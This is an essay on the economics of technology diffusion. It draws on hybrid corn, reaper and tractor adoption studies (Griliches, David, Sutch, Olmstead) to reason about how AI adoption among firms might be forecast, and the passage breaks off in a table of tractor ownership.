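# What the spread of farm technology implies for forecasts of AI adoption

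## How the spread of a technology is measured

Diffusion is the spread of a technology among its possible users over time. Sociologists and economists have studied it since the 1940s, and the economists' standard method goes back to Zvi Griliches's *Hybrid Corn* (1957). *Hybrid Corn* examined why farmers in some American states switched years before those in others to hybrid seed, a higher-yielding corn that breeders make by crossing inbred lines. A similar question now arises for artificial intelligence. Once a capable AI system is on sale, how many years pass before most firms, in most countries, do a serious share of their work with it?

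Surveys of AI use in firms cover only a few years, and nobody has yet seen the process reach its end. For many farm technologies, the record covers the whole process. A farming country contains hundreds of thousands of small producers, each deciding whether to buy a machine or a new seed. Governments have counted their acres, animals and equipment for over a century, and agronomists know roughly what a new seed costs and how much it adds to the yield. Few industries have data this good, and for many innovations no diffusion data exist at all, as Nancy Stokey (2020) points out in *Technology Diffusion*. The economic historian Paul David (2003), in *Zvi Griliches on Diffusion, Lags and Productivity Growth*, notes that Griliches, one of the field's two founders, could take his series from figures that the US Department of Agriculture had already published, while the other, Edwin Mansfield, who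 studied industrial equipment such as rolling mills, had to collect his own.

### The logistic curve

For 31 states and 132 smaller districts, Griliches had the percentage of corn acreage under hybrid seed, year by year. Almost every series traced a stretched S, slow at first, steep in the middle, then flat. He summarised each one with the logistic curve:

P(t) = K / (1 + e^−(a + bt))

Here P(t) is the percentage in use at time t. K is the ceiling, the level at which adoption stops rising, and it can be well below 100. The slope, b, sets how fast adoption rises once it has begun. The constant a moves the curve earlier or later without changing its shape. The yearly increase equals bP(K − P)/K, so it depends on current use and on how far use is from the ceiling. The increase peaks at bK/4 a year, when P reaches half of K.

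Rearranging the formula gives a straight line:

ln[P / (K − P)] = a + bt

The 10-90 time is the number of years adoption takes to rise from 10 to 90 percent of its ceiling. At 10 percent, P/(K − P) is 1/9, and its logarithm is −ln 9, or about −2.2. At 90 percent, the ratio is 9 and its logarithm is about 2.2. The logarithm therefore rises by 2 ln 9, about 4.4, and because it rises by b each year, the 10-90 time is 2 ln 9 / b, or about 4.4 / b. That is about 4.4 years when the slope b is 1 and about 17.6 years when it is 0.25.

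In a hypothetical county, farmers will eventually sow 80 percent of the wheat land with a new variety (K), and the share surveyed (P) is 16 percent in year 5 and 64 percent in year 10. The ratio P/(K − P) is 16/64 in year 5, with a logarithm of −1.39, and 64/16 in year 10, with a logarithm of 1.39. The logarithm rises by 2.77 in five years, so b is about 0.55 and the 10-90 time is about eight years. These values give an a of −4.16, and the county passes 8 percent, a tenth of its ceiling, midway through year 3.

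That calculation used a known ceiling, which a forecaster doesn't have early in a technology's spread. Suppose a second county has the same slope, a ceiling of only 40 percent and a slightly earlier curve (a = −3.47). Both counties are at 1.2 percent in year 0. In year 2 they are at 3.6 and 3.5 percent, a difference too small for any survey to detect. By year 10 the first has reached 64 percent and the second 36. Early data can therefore be enough to estimate the slope fairly well but tell a forecaster almost nothing about the ceiling. Griliches wrote after most of the rise had happened, and he still estimated the ceiling, K, by eye, plotting the points on special graph paper and adjusting K until they fell on a straight line.

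The start of the curve is also hard to define, because a logistic never reaches zero. Griliches used the date at which an area reached 10 percent of its ceiling, reasoning that by then good seed was on sale there in commercial quantities. The years before that date are not part of the 10-90 time. They are part of the adoption lag, the time between a technology becoming available somewhere and its use by a given firm, region or country. A forecast for AI needs both numbers, because a short 10-90 time can follow a long wait.

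Manuelli and Seshadri's *Frictionless Technology Diffusion* cites a 10-90 time of 15 years for a group of 21 innovations, and of 15 to 30 years for most of a larger collection of 265. Steam locomotives took 54 years. Hybrid corn took only 4 to 12 years, but those figures are for single states. As David observes, a curve for the whole United States would be much more drawn out than the curve for any one state, because Iowa started so long before Alabama. It would probably not be logistic either, since a sum of logistic curves with different origins usually isn't. Reading the flatter national slope as a sign that farmers gained little from the seed would mistake late starts for weak demand. It is easy to misread a world total for AI in the same way.

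Griliches called his choice of the logistic curve "somewhat arbitrary" and used it as a "summary device", a slightly more sophisticated average. Later critics wanted to drop it. Trajtenberg argues in *The Diffusion of Innovations* that relying on the logistic makes cases hard to compare and may badly bias the estimates. He proposes measuring speed by the average gap between the adoption dates of two randomly chosen users, which requires no assumption about the shape of the curve. But the older literature reports slopes and 10-90 times, so comparisons with farming have to use those measures.

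### Two explanations for one shape

One explanation for the S-shape is that people learn about a technology from its users. Mansfield supplied the usual version in 1961, and David sets out its steps. Suppose people meet at random and hear about the technology when they meet someone who already uses it. If a share P of the population are users, the chance that a meeting pairs a user with a non-user is proportional to P(1 − P). Such meetings are rare early on, when there are few users to learn from, and near the end, when few people are left to persuade. If a fixed fraction of them produce a new user, adoption follows exactly a logistic curve, and a larger fraction makes the curve steeper.

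People learning from each other helps explain why adoption follows an S-shaped curve, because delay alone cannot produce one. If everyone heard about a technology from an outside source, such as advertising, and then took time to act on it, adoption would rise fastest on the first day and slow down from then on. *Innovation Diffusion in Heterogeneous Populations* (Peyton Young, 2016) shows that this holds however much people differ in how quickly they act.

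In the rival account, everyone is fully informed from the start, but users differ in what they stand to gain. A harvesting machine costs the same on a large farm as on a small one but saves more wages on the large one, so there is an adoption threshold, a farm size above which buying the machine pays. As the machine gets cheaper or better, or as wages rise, the threshold falls, passing first the few very large farms, then the many medium-sized ones, then the few smallholdings. David works out a case that matches the learning account exactly. Farm sizes follow a log-logistic distribution, which is bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale, and the threshold falls at a constant percentage rate λ. Adoption then follows a logistic curve with slope b = γλ, where γ is a parameter of the distribution that is higher the more alike the farms are in size. If γ is halved, so that farms differ more in size,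 the 10-90 time doubles.

In that model, a steep slope is not evidence that the technology is especially profitable, because it may only mean that the potential users are similar. If the threshold stops falling, adoption stops too, and every remaining non-user is making a sensible decision not to adopt.

An S-shaped adoption curve can arise because people learn about a technology slowly, or because people who already know about it wait until adopting it is more worthwhile. The survey *Models of Technology Diffusion* treats the learning explanation, often called the epidemic model, as the most common one, and the probit model, in which firms differ, as its main rival. Combining the two does not help to tell them apart, because the combination generally reinforces the S shape, as Bronwyn Hall (2004) notes in *Innovation and Diffusion*. Manuelli and Seshadri also reproduce the S-shaped spread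 of the American tractor with a model that contains neither learning nor differences between farms, only profit-maximising responses to wages, prices and improving machines.

Very good data might rule out some mechanisms. Young plots two nearly identical curves, one from a learning-by-contact model and the other from a formula that no such model can generate, whatever mix of people it contains. The difference appears only in the ratio of new adoption to P(1 − P), where P is the share of people who have adopted. Under contact learning, this ratio must fall throughout. But the mechanisms differ most in the start-up phase, where measurement is worst. Griliches discarded all observations below 5 percent of the ceiling because the percentage errors were too large. Young does not regard the test as a substitute for data on individual decisions.

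A forecast of adoption depends a good deal on which account is right. If technologies spread slowly because people lack information, one that every manager has heard of within months should spread quickly. If the pace depends instead on how much different users gain, wide awareness makes little difference, and the things to watch are the technology's price, its quality and the wages of the people whose work it replaces.

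### What counts as adoption

The percentage P can stand for different things. Griliches measured the share of acreage, which is close to a share of output. Mansfield had no production data, so he counted the share of larger firms that had installed the equipment and, as Stokey explains, used this as a proxy for the share of output. Depth of use is a separate measure of how much of their own work adopters do with the technology.

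The share of producers who use a technology can differ widely from the share of acreage on which it is used. If 60 of 100 equal farms have each planted a new seed on a quarter of their land, the share of producers is 60 percent and the share of acreage is 15 percent. If instead the 20 largest of 100 farms own half the land and plant all of it with the new seed, and no other farm uses it, 20 percent of producers account for 50 percent of the acreage. *Hybrid Corn and the Economics of Innovation* (Griliches 1960) charts three measures for Iowa: the share of farmers who had tried hybrid seed, the share who had switched to it entirely, and the share of acreage planted with it. Almost no one planted a whole farm with hybrid seed the first time. Farmers began with a small part of their corn land, and only the very late adopters began with more.

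How deeply a farmer has adopted a new seed can be measured in acres, and the size of the farm sets the limit. Many technologies have no such natural unit or limit. *An Intensive Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Mestieri, 2010) separates the extensive margin of adoption (whether a technology is in use) from the intensive margin (how much it is used). A handbook chapter, *Technology Diffusion* (2022), warns that recording a technology's presence in a country leaves out how intensively people there use it. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, 2006) found that the spread of technologies does not follow a logistic curve when the measure includes intensity of use. One plausible reason is that use per user can keep growing long after the last user has adopted the technology.

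Surveys that ask firms whether they use AI measure the share of producers that use it. This is the easiest of these numbers to collect and probably the least informative about output. Unlike with hybrid corn, depth of use is also difficult to measure because the range of tasks AI can do keeps changing. A firm can use AI for more hours while using a smaller share of what AI can do.

### Complementary investment and the findings to test

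The price of a technology is often a small part of what it costs to use. Complementary investment is the spending on other equipment, skills or reorganisation without which the technology yields little. Even a new seed could require it. Hybrid corn drew more nutrients from the soil, and David writes that farmers might then need fertilizer and tanks to hold it, perhaps a new well, a way to control the weeds that the fertilizer also fed, and enough credit to buy seed again after a failed harvest, though he gives no figures for these. Hall reports an estimate by Erik Brynjolfsson that the full cost of a networked computer system was about ten times the cost of the hardware. He also notes that electric power took about 40 years to spread through American factories, which had to change their layout and divide up the work differently.

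Such spending slows adoption by raising its cost, and it delays the gains for adopters because reorganising takes time. Much of the money cannot be recovered. Hall therefore describes the choice as one between adopting now and adopting later, and waiting has value when there is uncertainty.

Four findings from the farm literature can be compared with the evidence on AI. The best known is the S-curve, the claim that an origin, a slope and a ceiling describe adoption in a given place. It is safest to read this as a claim about the number of users or the share of acreage, not about depth of use.

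Griliches held that differences in profitability explain much of why some areas adopted a new seed sooner, faster and more completely than others. He measured profitability by yield per acre and acres of corn per farm, which kept the claim testable. When sociologists objected that the seed also had to suit a farmer's habits and existing practices, he replied that these affected profitability too. As David remarks, this broadened the definition of profitability. If the definition is broad enough to include anything that affects adoption, profitability can explain any pattern and the claim can no longer be tested.

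The finding on complementary investment is that adoption and its benefits are delayed until users buy, learn or rearrange the other things the technology requires. This implies a gap between having a technology and getting much out of it, so testing the finding requires data on depth of use and productivity as well as the number of users.

Adoption also began at different times in different regions. Iowa passed its origin around 1936 and Georgia around 1948, largely because a hybrid bred for one climate did poorly in another. Breeders had to repeat the work of local adaptation, which means reshaping a technology so that it performs well in a particular place or trade. Griliches separated this delay in supply from any slowness among buyers, because southern farmers could hardly accept a seed that no one had yet bred for them.

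## Hybrid corn in the United States, 1933 to 1960

American farmers planted hybrid seed on about 0.1 percent of their corn acreage in 1933, when the US Department of Agriculture began its count, and on 96.3 percent in 1960, the last year of the series. Sutch (2011), in *The Impact of the 1936 Corn Belt Drought on American Farmers' Adoption*, puts the national share at 70 percent around 1946.

Those three figures support David's expectation that the national curve would not be logistic. On a logistic curve, the logarithm of P/(100 − P) rises by the same amount each year. Here it rises by about 0.6 a year up to 1946 and by less than 0.2 a year afterwards. The slower rise after 1946 comes largely from places that started late. The main states of the Corn Belt, the band of heavy corn growing that runs from western Ohio to eastern Nebraska, had switched completely by 1943, but in parts of Alabama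 and Georgia hybrids did not reach a tenth of the acreage until after 1948.

### The seed

Wind carries pollen from the tassels at the top of each corn plant to the silks of plants nearby, so the kernels on a single ear can have many different male parents. Before the 1930s a farmer chose good ears from his own field and saved their kernels to plant the next spring. Breeders call such corn open-pollinated.

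To make hybrid corn, a breeder first self-pollinates corn for four or more years and discards the poor lines. The surviving inbred lines are weaker than ordinary corn and yield less. Crossing two unrelated lines restores the vigour, and some of the crosses do markedly better than the original corn. George Shull and Edward East, working separately, published this result in 1908. The seed was far too expensive to sell because the weak inbred plants that bore it produced so little. In 1918 Donald Jones, at the Connecticut experiment station, suggested crossing two hybrids. In this "double cross", the mother plant is a vigorous hybrid and bears plenty of seed.

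Hybrid vigour does not carry over to the next generation. If a farmer sows kernels saved from a hybrid field, the new plants suffer from inbreeding and the yield drops significantly, so he has to buy fresh seed every spring. Sutch (2008) reports in *Henry Agard Wallace, the Iowa Corn Yield Tests, and the Adoption* that many farmers resented this because they took pride in their skill at picking seed. The need for fresh seed gave seed companies repeat sales, which later paid for a good deal of breeding.

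Each area needed its own hybrid because growing seasons, soils, insects and diseases differ. Griliches therefore called hybrid corn the "invention of a method of inventing". Jones's method was available everywhere after 1918, but some areas lacked good seed.

### Why some districts started late

In Griliches's study of 132 districts, parts of Iowa and Illinois were the first to reach their origin, the 10 percent mark, in 1935. *Technology Diffusion* reports that Oklahoma followed in 1945 and the last parts of Alabama in 1949. To find out whether buyers or sellers caused these gaps, Griliches used state yield tests to identify the year when hybrids first clearly outyielded ordinary corn in each area. He then ranked the areas by that year and by the year they reached 10 percent. The two rankings were nearly the same, with a correlation of 0.93, so most of the areas that started late had also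 received good seed late.

Griliches argued that the seed arrived late in some areas because seed producers went first where they expected the largest profits. A salesman could visit many more big corn growers in a day in central Iowa than in Georgia. Commercial production therefore took off in the heart of the Corn Belt, although Jones had made his discovery in Connecticut. Griliches measured market density by corn acreage as a share of farmland. The rank correlation between this measure and the date of entry was 0.7, or 0.9 when he left out the Southeast.

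The cost of entry also mattered, and it depended on how much existing breeding material a company could reuse. A hybrid bred for Illinois has a fair chance of doing well some way to the east or west, where the season is about as long, but a much poorer chance to the north or south. The seed therefore spread faster along lines of latitude. Griliches also used the pedigrees of the hybrids recommended in each area to calculate what share of their parent lines came from the Corn Belt. That share correlated with the date of origin at 0.8 across states and 0.7 across districts.

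He needed a simpler stand-in for the cost of entry in his statistical explanation of the origins, so he used the earliest date at which hybrids had entered any adjoining district. Together with market density, that date accounted for much of the variation. This is a weak test of the profit explanation, though, because a neighbour's date will predict a district's own date whenever hybrids spread gradually from one district to the next, whether because breeders reuse their lines or because farmers learn from those in the next county.

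The late spread of hybrid corn in the Southeast is also hard to explain by profit alone. Griliches attributed the delay to the thin market, to the region's public experiment stations, which produced few useful hybrids until the mid-1940s, and to obstacles that private companies met there. Stations in Minnesota and Wisconsin began hybrid research very early and did far more of it than corn's importance to those states would suggest, which is partly why hybrids moved north faster than south. Public research budgets and local rules therefore shifted the start of adoption by years in either direction, and a forecaster who looked only at the size of each market would have missed this.

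### Slopes, ceilings and the gain per farm

Griliches reported the speed of adoption as a slope. A slope of 1.0 means that hybrids took four years to go from 12 to 88 percent of their ceiling share of the acreage, and a slope of 0.5 means that they took eight. Over that range, the natural logarithm of P/(K − P), where P is the hybrid share and K is the ceiling, rises by about four, from −2 to 2.

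Iowa farmers planted hybrids on 6 percent of their corn acreage in 1935 and 90 percent in 1940, a logistic slope of 0.99. Adoption was slower farther from Iowa and slowest in parts of the Southeast and the Mississippi Delta. Alabama farmers started up to 14 years after the first Iowa districts and took longer to switch once they had started.

In most places, farmers could get as much seed as they wanted after the first few years, so Griliches looked to the buyers to explain the slopes. He took it as settled that hybrids yielded 15 to 20 percent more than ordinary corn nearly everywhere. That meant a gain of 9 to 12 bushels an acre on land that yielded 60, but only 3 or 4 on land that yielded 20. The total gain also depended on acreage. A farmer with 100 acres of the better land stood to gain around 1,000 bushels a year, and one with 10 acres of the poorer land around 35. Together, average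 yield and corn acres per farm explained much of the variation in slopes.

A bigger gain gives farmers a stronger reason to switch, and Griliches argued that it should also make them switch sooner because it is easier to notice. Farmers doubted the new seed and wanted to see the results for themselves. Yields vary from field to field and year to year, so it takes more trials to tell two seeds apart when the difference between them is small. A farmer may notice an extra 12 bushels in one or two harvests, while bad weather can hide an extra 3 for many years. If Griliches was right, profitability speeds up adoption partly by speeding up learning. A correlation between profit and slope is therefore consistent with both explanations of the S-shape, slow learning and differences between users, and cannot be used to choose between them.

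David criticises the study for offering no real model of the individual farmer's choice and for ignoring fixed costs. Fixed costs would explain why acres per farm should matter at all, because the time a farmer spends learning about the seed, running a trial and dealing with a salesman every year does not rise with acreage, while the cost of the seed does.

The same two measures of profitability also accounted for much of the difference in ceilings. By 1959 farmers in most of the Corn Belt planted hybrids on nearly 100 percent of their corn land, and the South seemed to be heading for 70 to 80 percent. In the dry western parts of Nebraska, South Dakota and Kansas, use had levelled off at 30 to 60 percent because hybrids were profitable there only on better or irrigated land. No farmer loses by switching where the average gain is large, but where it is small, many would get nothing back for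 their money and reasonably keep their old seed.

The good corn areas got hybrid seed first, adopted it faster and gained more from each acre. Griliches inferred that an innovation of this kind may widen the gap between rich and poor regions, and he thought many other innovations probably shared the pattern.

### What Iowa farmers told interviewers

Acreage figures cannot show what individual farmers knew or whom they listened to. According to Iowa State University's *Changing How We Understand Change*, the Iowa experiment station paid for a study in 1942 by the sociologist Bryce Ryan, who sent his assistant Neal Gross to interview 300 farmers around the towns of Scranton and Grand Junction. Ryan and Gross published their first results in 1943 and a longer account, *Acceptance and diffusion of hybrid corn seed in two Iowa communities*, in 1950.

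Most of the farmers first heard of hybrid seed from salesmen, but their neighbours did the most to persuade them to try it. Their adoption dates formed a bell-shaped curve, with a few early, a few late and most in the middle. Younger and better-educated farmers tended to switch sooner. These findings rely on farmers' memories of decisions made up to fifteen years before. Farmers probably remembered when they first planted the seed better than they remembered who had persuaded them.

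Iowa farmers took an average of seven years to adopt hybrid seed after first hearing of it, according to *How Farm People Accept New Ideas*, a 1955 Iowa State College report. That is longer than the state as a whole took to go from 10 to 90 percent adoption. Both figures can be right if most farmers heard about the seed well before anyone bought much of it. On the curve implied by the 1935 and 1940 figures, Iowa reached the halfway point late in 1937. The typical farmer would therefore have heard of hybrids in 1930 or 1931, when hybrid acreage was negligible, and known about them for about five years by the time the state reached 10 percent.

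Not knowing that the seed existed can therefore explain little of the delay in Iowa. Farmers who had heard of it might still have doubted that it worked, and they usually planted a small amount first, which was a way to find out. They might also have judged, correctly, that it was not yet worth the price.

Ryan and Gross judged late adopters more harshly. They thought hybrids had been profitable since the early 1930s, and described farmers who would not even try them until after 1937 or 1938 as conservative "beyond all demands of reasonable business methods". They saw late adopters as bound by rural tradition and early adopters as flexible, calculating and urbanised.

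Griliches doubted that such traits could explain his map. He had tried and failed to explain differences between states with indexes of the standard of living. He conceded that personality, education and social position matter for predicting which individual will be first or last to adopt. But he claimed that these traits vary little from one area to another, or cancel out over a whole region, so economic variables determine the regional pattern.

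His evidence for that was thinner than his evidence on yields. As he admitted, poor people and poor corn were very closely correlated in the United States, so slow adoption in a Southern district could reflect either poor land or poor farmers, who may lack the credit to buy seed even when it would be profitable. He pointed to the western edge of the Corn Belt, where adoption was slow and the corn was poor but the farmers were not. That case shows that poor corn land is enough to slow adoption, but poverty could still have had an effect in Alabama.

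### Whether the early seed paid

Both sides of that dispute assumed that hybrid seed was a good buy from the start. Griliches's figure of a 15 to 20 percent gain came from sources dated between 1940 and 1952, after the seed had improved. Sutch examined the Iowa corn yield tests, in which a volunteer farmer in each of twelve districts grew several varieties side by side in the same way. The hybrids nearly always yielded more, but from 1926 to 1933 their average advantage was only 9.3 percent. It was 7 percent in the eastern Iowa district where farmers first adopted the seed in quantity.

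The average Iowa yield in those years was 38.2 bushels an acre, so a typical farmer could expect an extra 3.6 bushels from hybrid seed. The skilled farmers who ran the tests got 61.3 bushels from ordinary corn and could expect an extra 5.7. Corn had sold for 80 to 85 cents a bushel in the late 1920s, but it sold for only 32 cents in 1931 and 1932. Hybrid seed cost about 6 dollars a bushel. In his 2008 paper, Sutch assumed that a bushel of seed planted two acres, so the seed cost 3 dollars an acre. At 32 cents a bushel, a farmer needed about nine extra bushels an acre to cover that cost but could expect only four to six.

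Sutch later corrected the seeding rate. A bushel of seed planted three acres, so the cost was 2 dollars an acre and the farmer needed just over six extra bushels an acre to cover it. Hybrids were a clear waste of money for everyone under the first assumption. With the corrected rate, a typical farmer would still have lost money by buying them, but one of the best farmers would have come within about half a bushel an acre of breaking even.

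The calculation also counts the full price of hybrid seed as an added cost, as if the farmer's ordinary seed had been free. That is nearly right for the many farmers who saved their own seed, but some bought it. Meyers and Rhode (2021), in *Yield Performance of Corn under Heat Stress*, found that hybrid seed cost about three and a half times as much as open-pollinated seed in the late 1930s. If the same ratio held in 1932, a farmer who was already buying seed paid only about $1.40 an acre extra for hybrids, and four and a half more bushels an acre would have covered it.

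The price of corn matters even more. At 60 cents a bushel, an extra 3.3 bushels an acre covers the 2-dollar cost of the seed, and the typical farmer could expect to gain more than that. Sutch's calculation therefore explains very well why almost nobody bought hybrid seed in 1932, at the bottom of the Depression, but it is less convincing for the whole period up to 1936.

It also undermines Griliches's general view less than Sutch suggests. Griliches had predicted that where farmers seemed to be passing up a profit, closer study would show that the change was less profitable than it looked. The Iowa farmers who waited seem to fit this prediction. The problem is greater for Ryan and Gross's account, because at least until the middle of the decade, many of the people they considered backward had simply worked out that switching would not be profitable.

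### Promotion

Even if the seed did not pay, a few farmers bought it. Sutch attributes their purchases to salesmanship, much of it by Henry A. Wallace. Wallace edited *Wallaces' Farmer*, a magazine that a large share of corn and hog farmers read, and used it to promote hybrid corn. In 1926 he founded the company that became Pioneer Hi-Bred, the largest seller of the seed. He became Secretary of Agriculture in 1933 and kept his financial interest in the company. His department's 1936 yearbook carried a headline about yield advances of up to 35 percent, several times the average gain in the Iowa tests.

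The company's salesmen offered reluctant farmers enough free seed for half their corn land, and the farmers planted their usual seed on the other half. At harvest the company took half of the extra crop from its side. The salesmen usually made this offer to one farmer on each lane, hoping that his neighbours would see the results. Ryan and Gross found that neighbours did most of the persuading, but the company had arranged some of this through its offers.

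On these terms a farmer risked very little. If the hybrids gave him four more bushels an acre, the company collected two of them, worth 64 cents at 1932 prices, instead of the list price of 2 dollars an acre. Meyers and Rhode object that Sutch's calculation leaves out such subsidies and treats the seed price as fixed, although sellers adjusted it to the market. Pioneer's average price fell from 10.43 dollars a bushel for the 1930 planting to 6.51 for the 1932 crop. Some early farmers therefore made a sensible choice on the terms they were offered, even if the seed was not worth its list price.

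### Drought and better seed

The Corn Belt had a severe drought in 1934 and one of the worst on record in the summer of 1936. In each of those years, Iowa farmers left 30 to 40 percent of their planted corn unharvested because it was not worth harvesting. Hybrids tolerated the heat much better. The president of one seed company recalled that in many parts of Iowa they yielded about twice as much as the other corn on the same farm. In the spring of 1937, the hybrid share of corn acreage rose by 21 percentage points in Iowa and 22 in Illinois. Pioneer sold 40,586 bushels for that planting, up from 16,525 in 1933, at a price about 50 percent higher.

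Sutch concludes that the drought led farmers to adopt hybrids. Seed companies then spent their new profits on research, and the better seed gave the remaining farmers a reason to switch even in normal years. One important variety came directly from the droughts. In 1934 a farmer testing experimental lines for Wallace's company lost most of his plants. He kept working with the survivors, which led to a hardy hybrid that the company began selling in 1936.

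Drought does not explain the timing of adoption everywhere. In the leading district, in eastern Iowa, hybrids covered 40 percent of the corn acreage in 1936, and farmers planted that crop before the summer drought began. The 1934 drought does not easily explain that share either, because hybrids beat ordinary corn by only 6 percent in the district's tests that year. In 1937 the hybrid share also rose by 18 percentage points in Ohio and 17 in Indiana, although the Corn Belt in western Ohio and Indiana was largely outside the area of severe drought.

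Sutch tested the idea with regressions on 44 Corn Belt districts, using two explanatory variables: the normal corn yield and the percentage by which the 1936 yield fell short of it. Both had the effect he expected, but the effect of normal yield, the variable Griliches had relied on, was much larger. A district with a normal yield 10 bushels higher reached 40 percent hybrid use about two and a half years sooner, while a district that lost half its crop in 1936 reached it only about nine months sooner than one that lost nothing. Between 1936 and 1937, hybrid use rose about 11 percentage points more in districts with a normal yield 10 bushels higher, and about 4 points more in districts that had lost half their crop than in those that had lost nothing.

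Meyers and Rhode checked the drought account against records they found in Griliches's personal papers. In the Iowa trials from 1926 to 1941, they found, as Sutch had, that extreme drought raised the hybrids' relative yield. They put the increase at 6 to 14 percentage points, depending on the statistical method. Elsewhere, from 1937 on, hybrids outyielded ordinary corn in both good and bad weather, and drought did not reliably widen the gap. On farms that grew both kinds between 1939 and 1953, the average difference was 6 bushels an acre.

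These wider records begin after the 1936 drought, so they cannot show how that year's seed performed outside Iowa. They do make it unlikely that most of the country adopted hybrids for protection against drought. The drought probably led farmers in the western Corn Belt to switch a season or so earlier. Sutch suggests that hybrid corn might have failed altogether without the droughts, Wallace's promotion, and the research that followed. That claim cannot be tested, and the gain from hybrids in ordinary years makes it hard to believe.

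His point about improvement is stronger. In the Iowa tests, the average advantage of hybrids rose from 9 percent in 1926–1933 to 16 percent in 1937–1939. In 1989 and 1990, researchers planted 41 of Pioneer's once-popular hybrids side by side and found that breeding had raised yields by 1.16 bushels an acre per year. A farmer who turned down hybrid seed in 1932 and bought it in 1938 had not necessarily changed his mind, because the seed was better and the corn price was different, but adoption data count both decisions as being about the same technology.

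Yields rose for other reasons besides better seed. American farmers averaged about 25 bushels of corn an acre before 1936 and about 135 at the start of this century. Yields of wheat, cotton, oats and barley began to rise at around the same time as corn yields, though none of these crops had commercial hybrids. Sutch attributes most of that common rise to cheap synthetic fertilizer. In corn, the seed, the fertilizer and the tractor depended on each other. Breeders developed plants that could stand close together and use more nitrogen, but a farmer could not narrow his rows while a horse had to walk between them. Corn Belt farmers planted 9 percent of their corn with tractor planters in 1939 and 44 percent in 1946. By 1943 they had all bought the new seed, but many still lacked the machinery to get the most from it.

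### Ceilings set before the end

Griliches's data ended in the mid-1950s, when Southern farmers were still switching, so some of the ceilings he set by eye were guesses about future adoption. The economist Robert Dixon re-estimated the curves with later data in 1980, and Griliches published a reply. Later data matter most for estimating the ceilings, and a wrong ceiling also distorts the estimated slope.

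Suppose that hybrid use in a state is on its way to 100 percent with a slope of 0.4. An economist has data for the 7.6 years it takes to rise from 10 percent to 70, and guesses that it will stop at 80. The last few observations then look like the end of the process. The economist calculates the slope from the first and last points and gets 0.51, more than a quarter too high. The economist would wrongly report that the state's farmers were quick to adopt and that a fifth of their land would never suit the seed. Because the curve's shape adjusts to the assumed ceiling, it can fit the data quite well up to that point even when the ceiling is wrong.

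Griliches wrote in 1960 that his ceilings were "not unique or constant" and would change with better hybrids, better markets for corn or large changes in acreage. At least two of the things that determine profit were changing throughout the period. Breeders kept improving the seed, and Meyers and Rhode's records show the price of hybrid seed falling from 3.5 times that of ordinary seed in the late 1930s to 1.8 times in the mid-1950s. Griliches had collected seed prices but left them out because he thought they varied too little from place to place to matter. That is a reasonable ground for omitting them from a comparison of regions but a poor one for omitting them from a projection, because a price that halves everywhere can make the seed profitable for more farmers.

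Griliches (1998) wrote in his introduction to *R&D and Productivity* that he had been "not entirely happy" with a curve that depended only on time. In an appendix to his thesis, he had explored an alternative in which adoption responded directly to profitability, driven by rising relative yields and a falling seed price. When he tried to explain yearly changes in hybrid use by changes in prices and in the seed's advantage, the upward trend was so strong that those variables added nothing significant to the explanation. An economist with such data can fit the curve closely without learning which causes would have to change to stop adoption or restart it.

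## The reaper and the tractor

A farmer could try hybrid corn on a few rows, but he had to buy a whole machine. Economists who study farm machines have therefore focused mostly on farm size. Their two main cases are the horse-drawn reaper, which American farmers took up in the 1850s, and the tractor, which spread mostly between 1920 and 1960.

### The reaper and the size of farms

Before the reaper, harvest workers cut wheat by hand. Obed Hussey patented a reaping machine in 1833 and Cyrus McCormick another in 1834, but for twenty years farmers bought few of either. Rhodes (2016), in *Reaping the Benefits of the Reaper*, reports that McCormick sold two machines in 1840 and 29 in 1843. In 1859 he and his brothers made and sold more than 5,000. The traditional explanation for the boom of the mid-1850s is the Crimean War, which limited Russian grain exports and pushed up the price of wheat.

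Paul David proposed a different explanation in 1966, based on the adoption threshold. If a reaper costs its owner C a year in interest and wear, and saves s in harvest wages on each acre, the threshold is C/s acres of grain. If the reaper costs 30 dollars a year and saves 75 cents an acre, the threshold is 40 acres. If wages then rise by a third, the saving becomes a dollar an acre and the threshold falls to 30 acres.

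According to *Pre-Frontier Reaper Adoption in the Shenandoah*, an undated study of McCormick's sales records, David's assumptions implied a threshold of about 46 acres of wheat at the start of the 1850s. From 1849 to 1853 the threshold was 21 acres above what the average farm grew, and over the next four years the gap shrank to 5 acres. Farms were getting larger as grain growing moved to the Midwest. Railway builders there were also competing for workers, so wages rose relative to the price of a reaper.

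David's calculation assumes that each farmer bought a machine only for his own fields. *The Mechanization of Reaping and Mowing in American Agriculture, 1833–1870* (Olmstead 1975) checked this against a random sample from McCormick's ledgers. Joint buyers accounted for 24 percent of the reapers in 1854 and 23 percent in 1859, excluding cases where the second person only guaranteed the loan. Owners also cut grain for hire. McCormick advertised in 1849 that many buyers had earned back the price in one year by harvesting for neighbours. This was a sales claim, but farmers' diaries from the period also mention sharing.

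If farmers share a reaper, the threshold applies to the total acreage it cuts. On David's figures, the average farm grew about 25 acres of wheat around 1850, so two average neighbours together had enough to pass the threshold. Pomfret (1974), in *The Introduction of the Mechanical Reaper in Canada 1850-70*, puts the capacity of one reaper at around 110 acres a year, enough for four such farms. Neighbouring fields ripen at about the same time, so farmers who shared would sometimes have to wait their turn. Even so, small farms alone are a poor explanation for the lack of buyers before 1853.

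Olmstead also objected that David treated the reaper as the same machine throughout. McCormick later admitted that the two he sold in 1840 were not very useful, and Hussey's cutter clogged in damp grain. Early reapers needed a second worker to rake off the cut grain, while self-raking models needed only one operator. McCormick built his first self-raking reaper in 1861, and by 1864 they made up two-thirds of his output. They came too late to explain the boom of the 1850s, but they later made the reaper worth buying for more farmers.

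Pomfret kept David's threshold but replaced the average farm with the whole range of farm sizes in Ontario, where farmers took up the reaper about a decade later than in the United States. He could then calculate how many reapers farmers would have bought if one of the causes had been absent. Better design mattered most, followed by acreage per farm, and then by wages and machine prices, which David had put first. A wage rise added few buyers until the threshold had fallen into the range of common farm sizes. Pomfret assumed that Ontario farmers did not share machines, and he found no evidence that this assumption distorted the results.

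### Two measures of the tractor's spread

The early tractors of the 1900s were enormous and modelled on steam ploughs. *Reshaping the Landscape* (Olmstead and Rhode, 2001) compiles census figures on how many farms had tractors, and separately estimates the shares of farm pulling power that came from tractors and from horses and mules.

| Percent | 1920 | 1930 | 1940 | 1950 | 1959–60 | 1969 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
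| **Farms with a tractor** | | | | | | |
| United States | 3.6 | 13.5 | 23.1 | 46.9 | 72.3 | 80.8 |
| West North Central (Dakotas to Missouri) | 8.4 | 26.5 | 44.7 | 71.8 | 88.0 | 88.0 |
| East North Central (Ohio to Wisconsin) | 5.1 | 24.7 | 39.9 | 69.4 | 88.8 | 87.6 |
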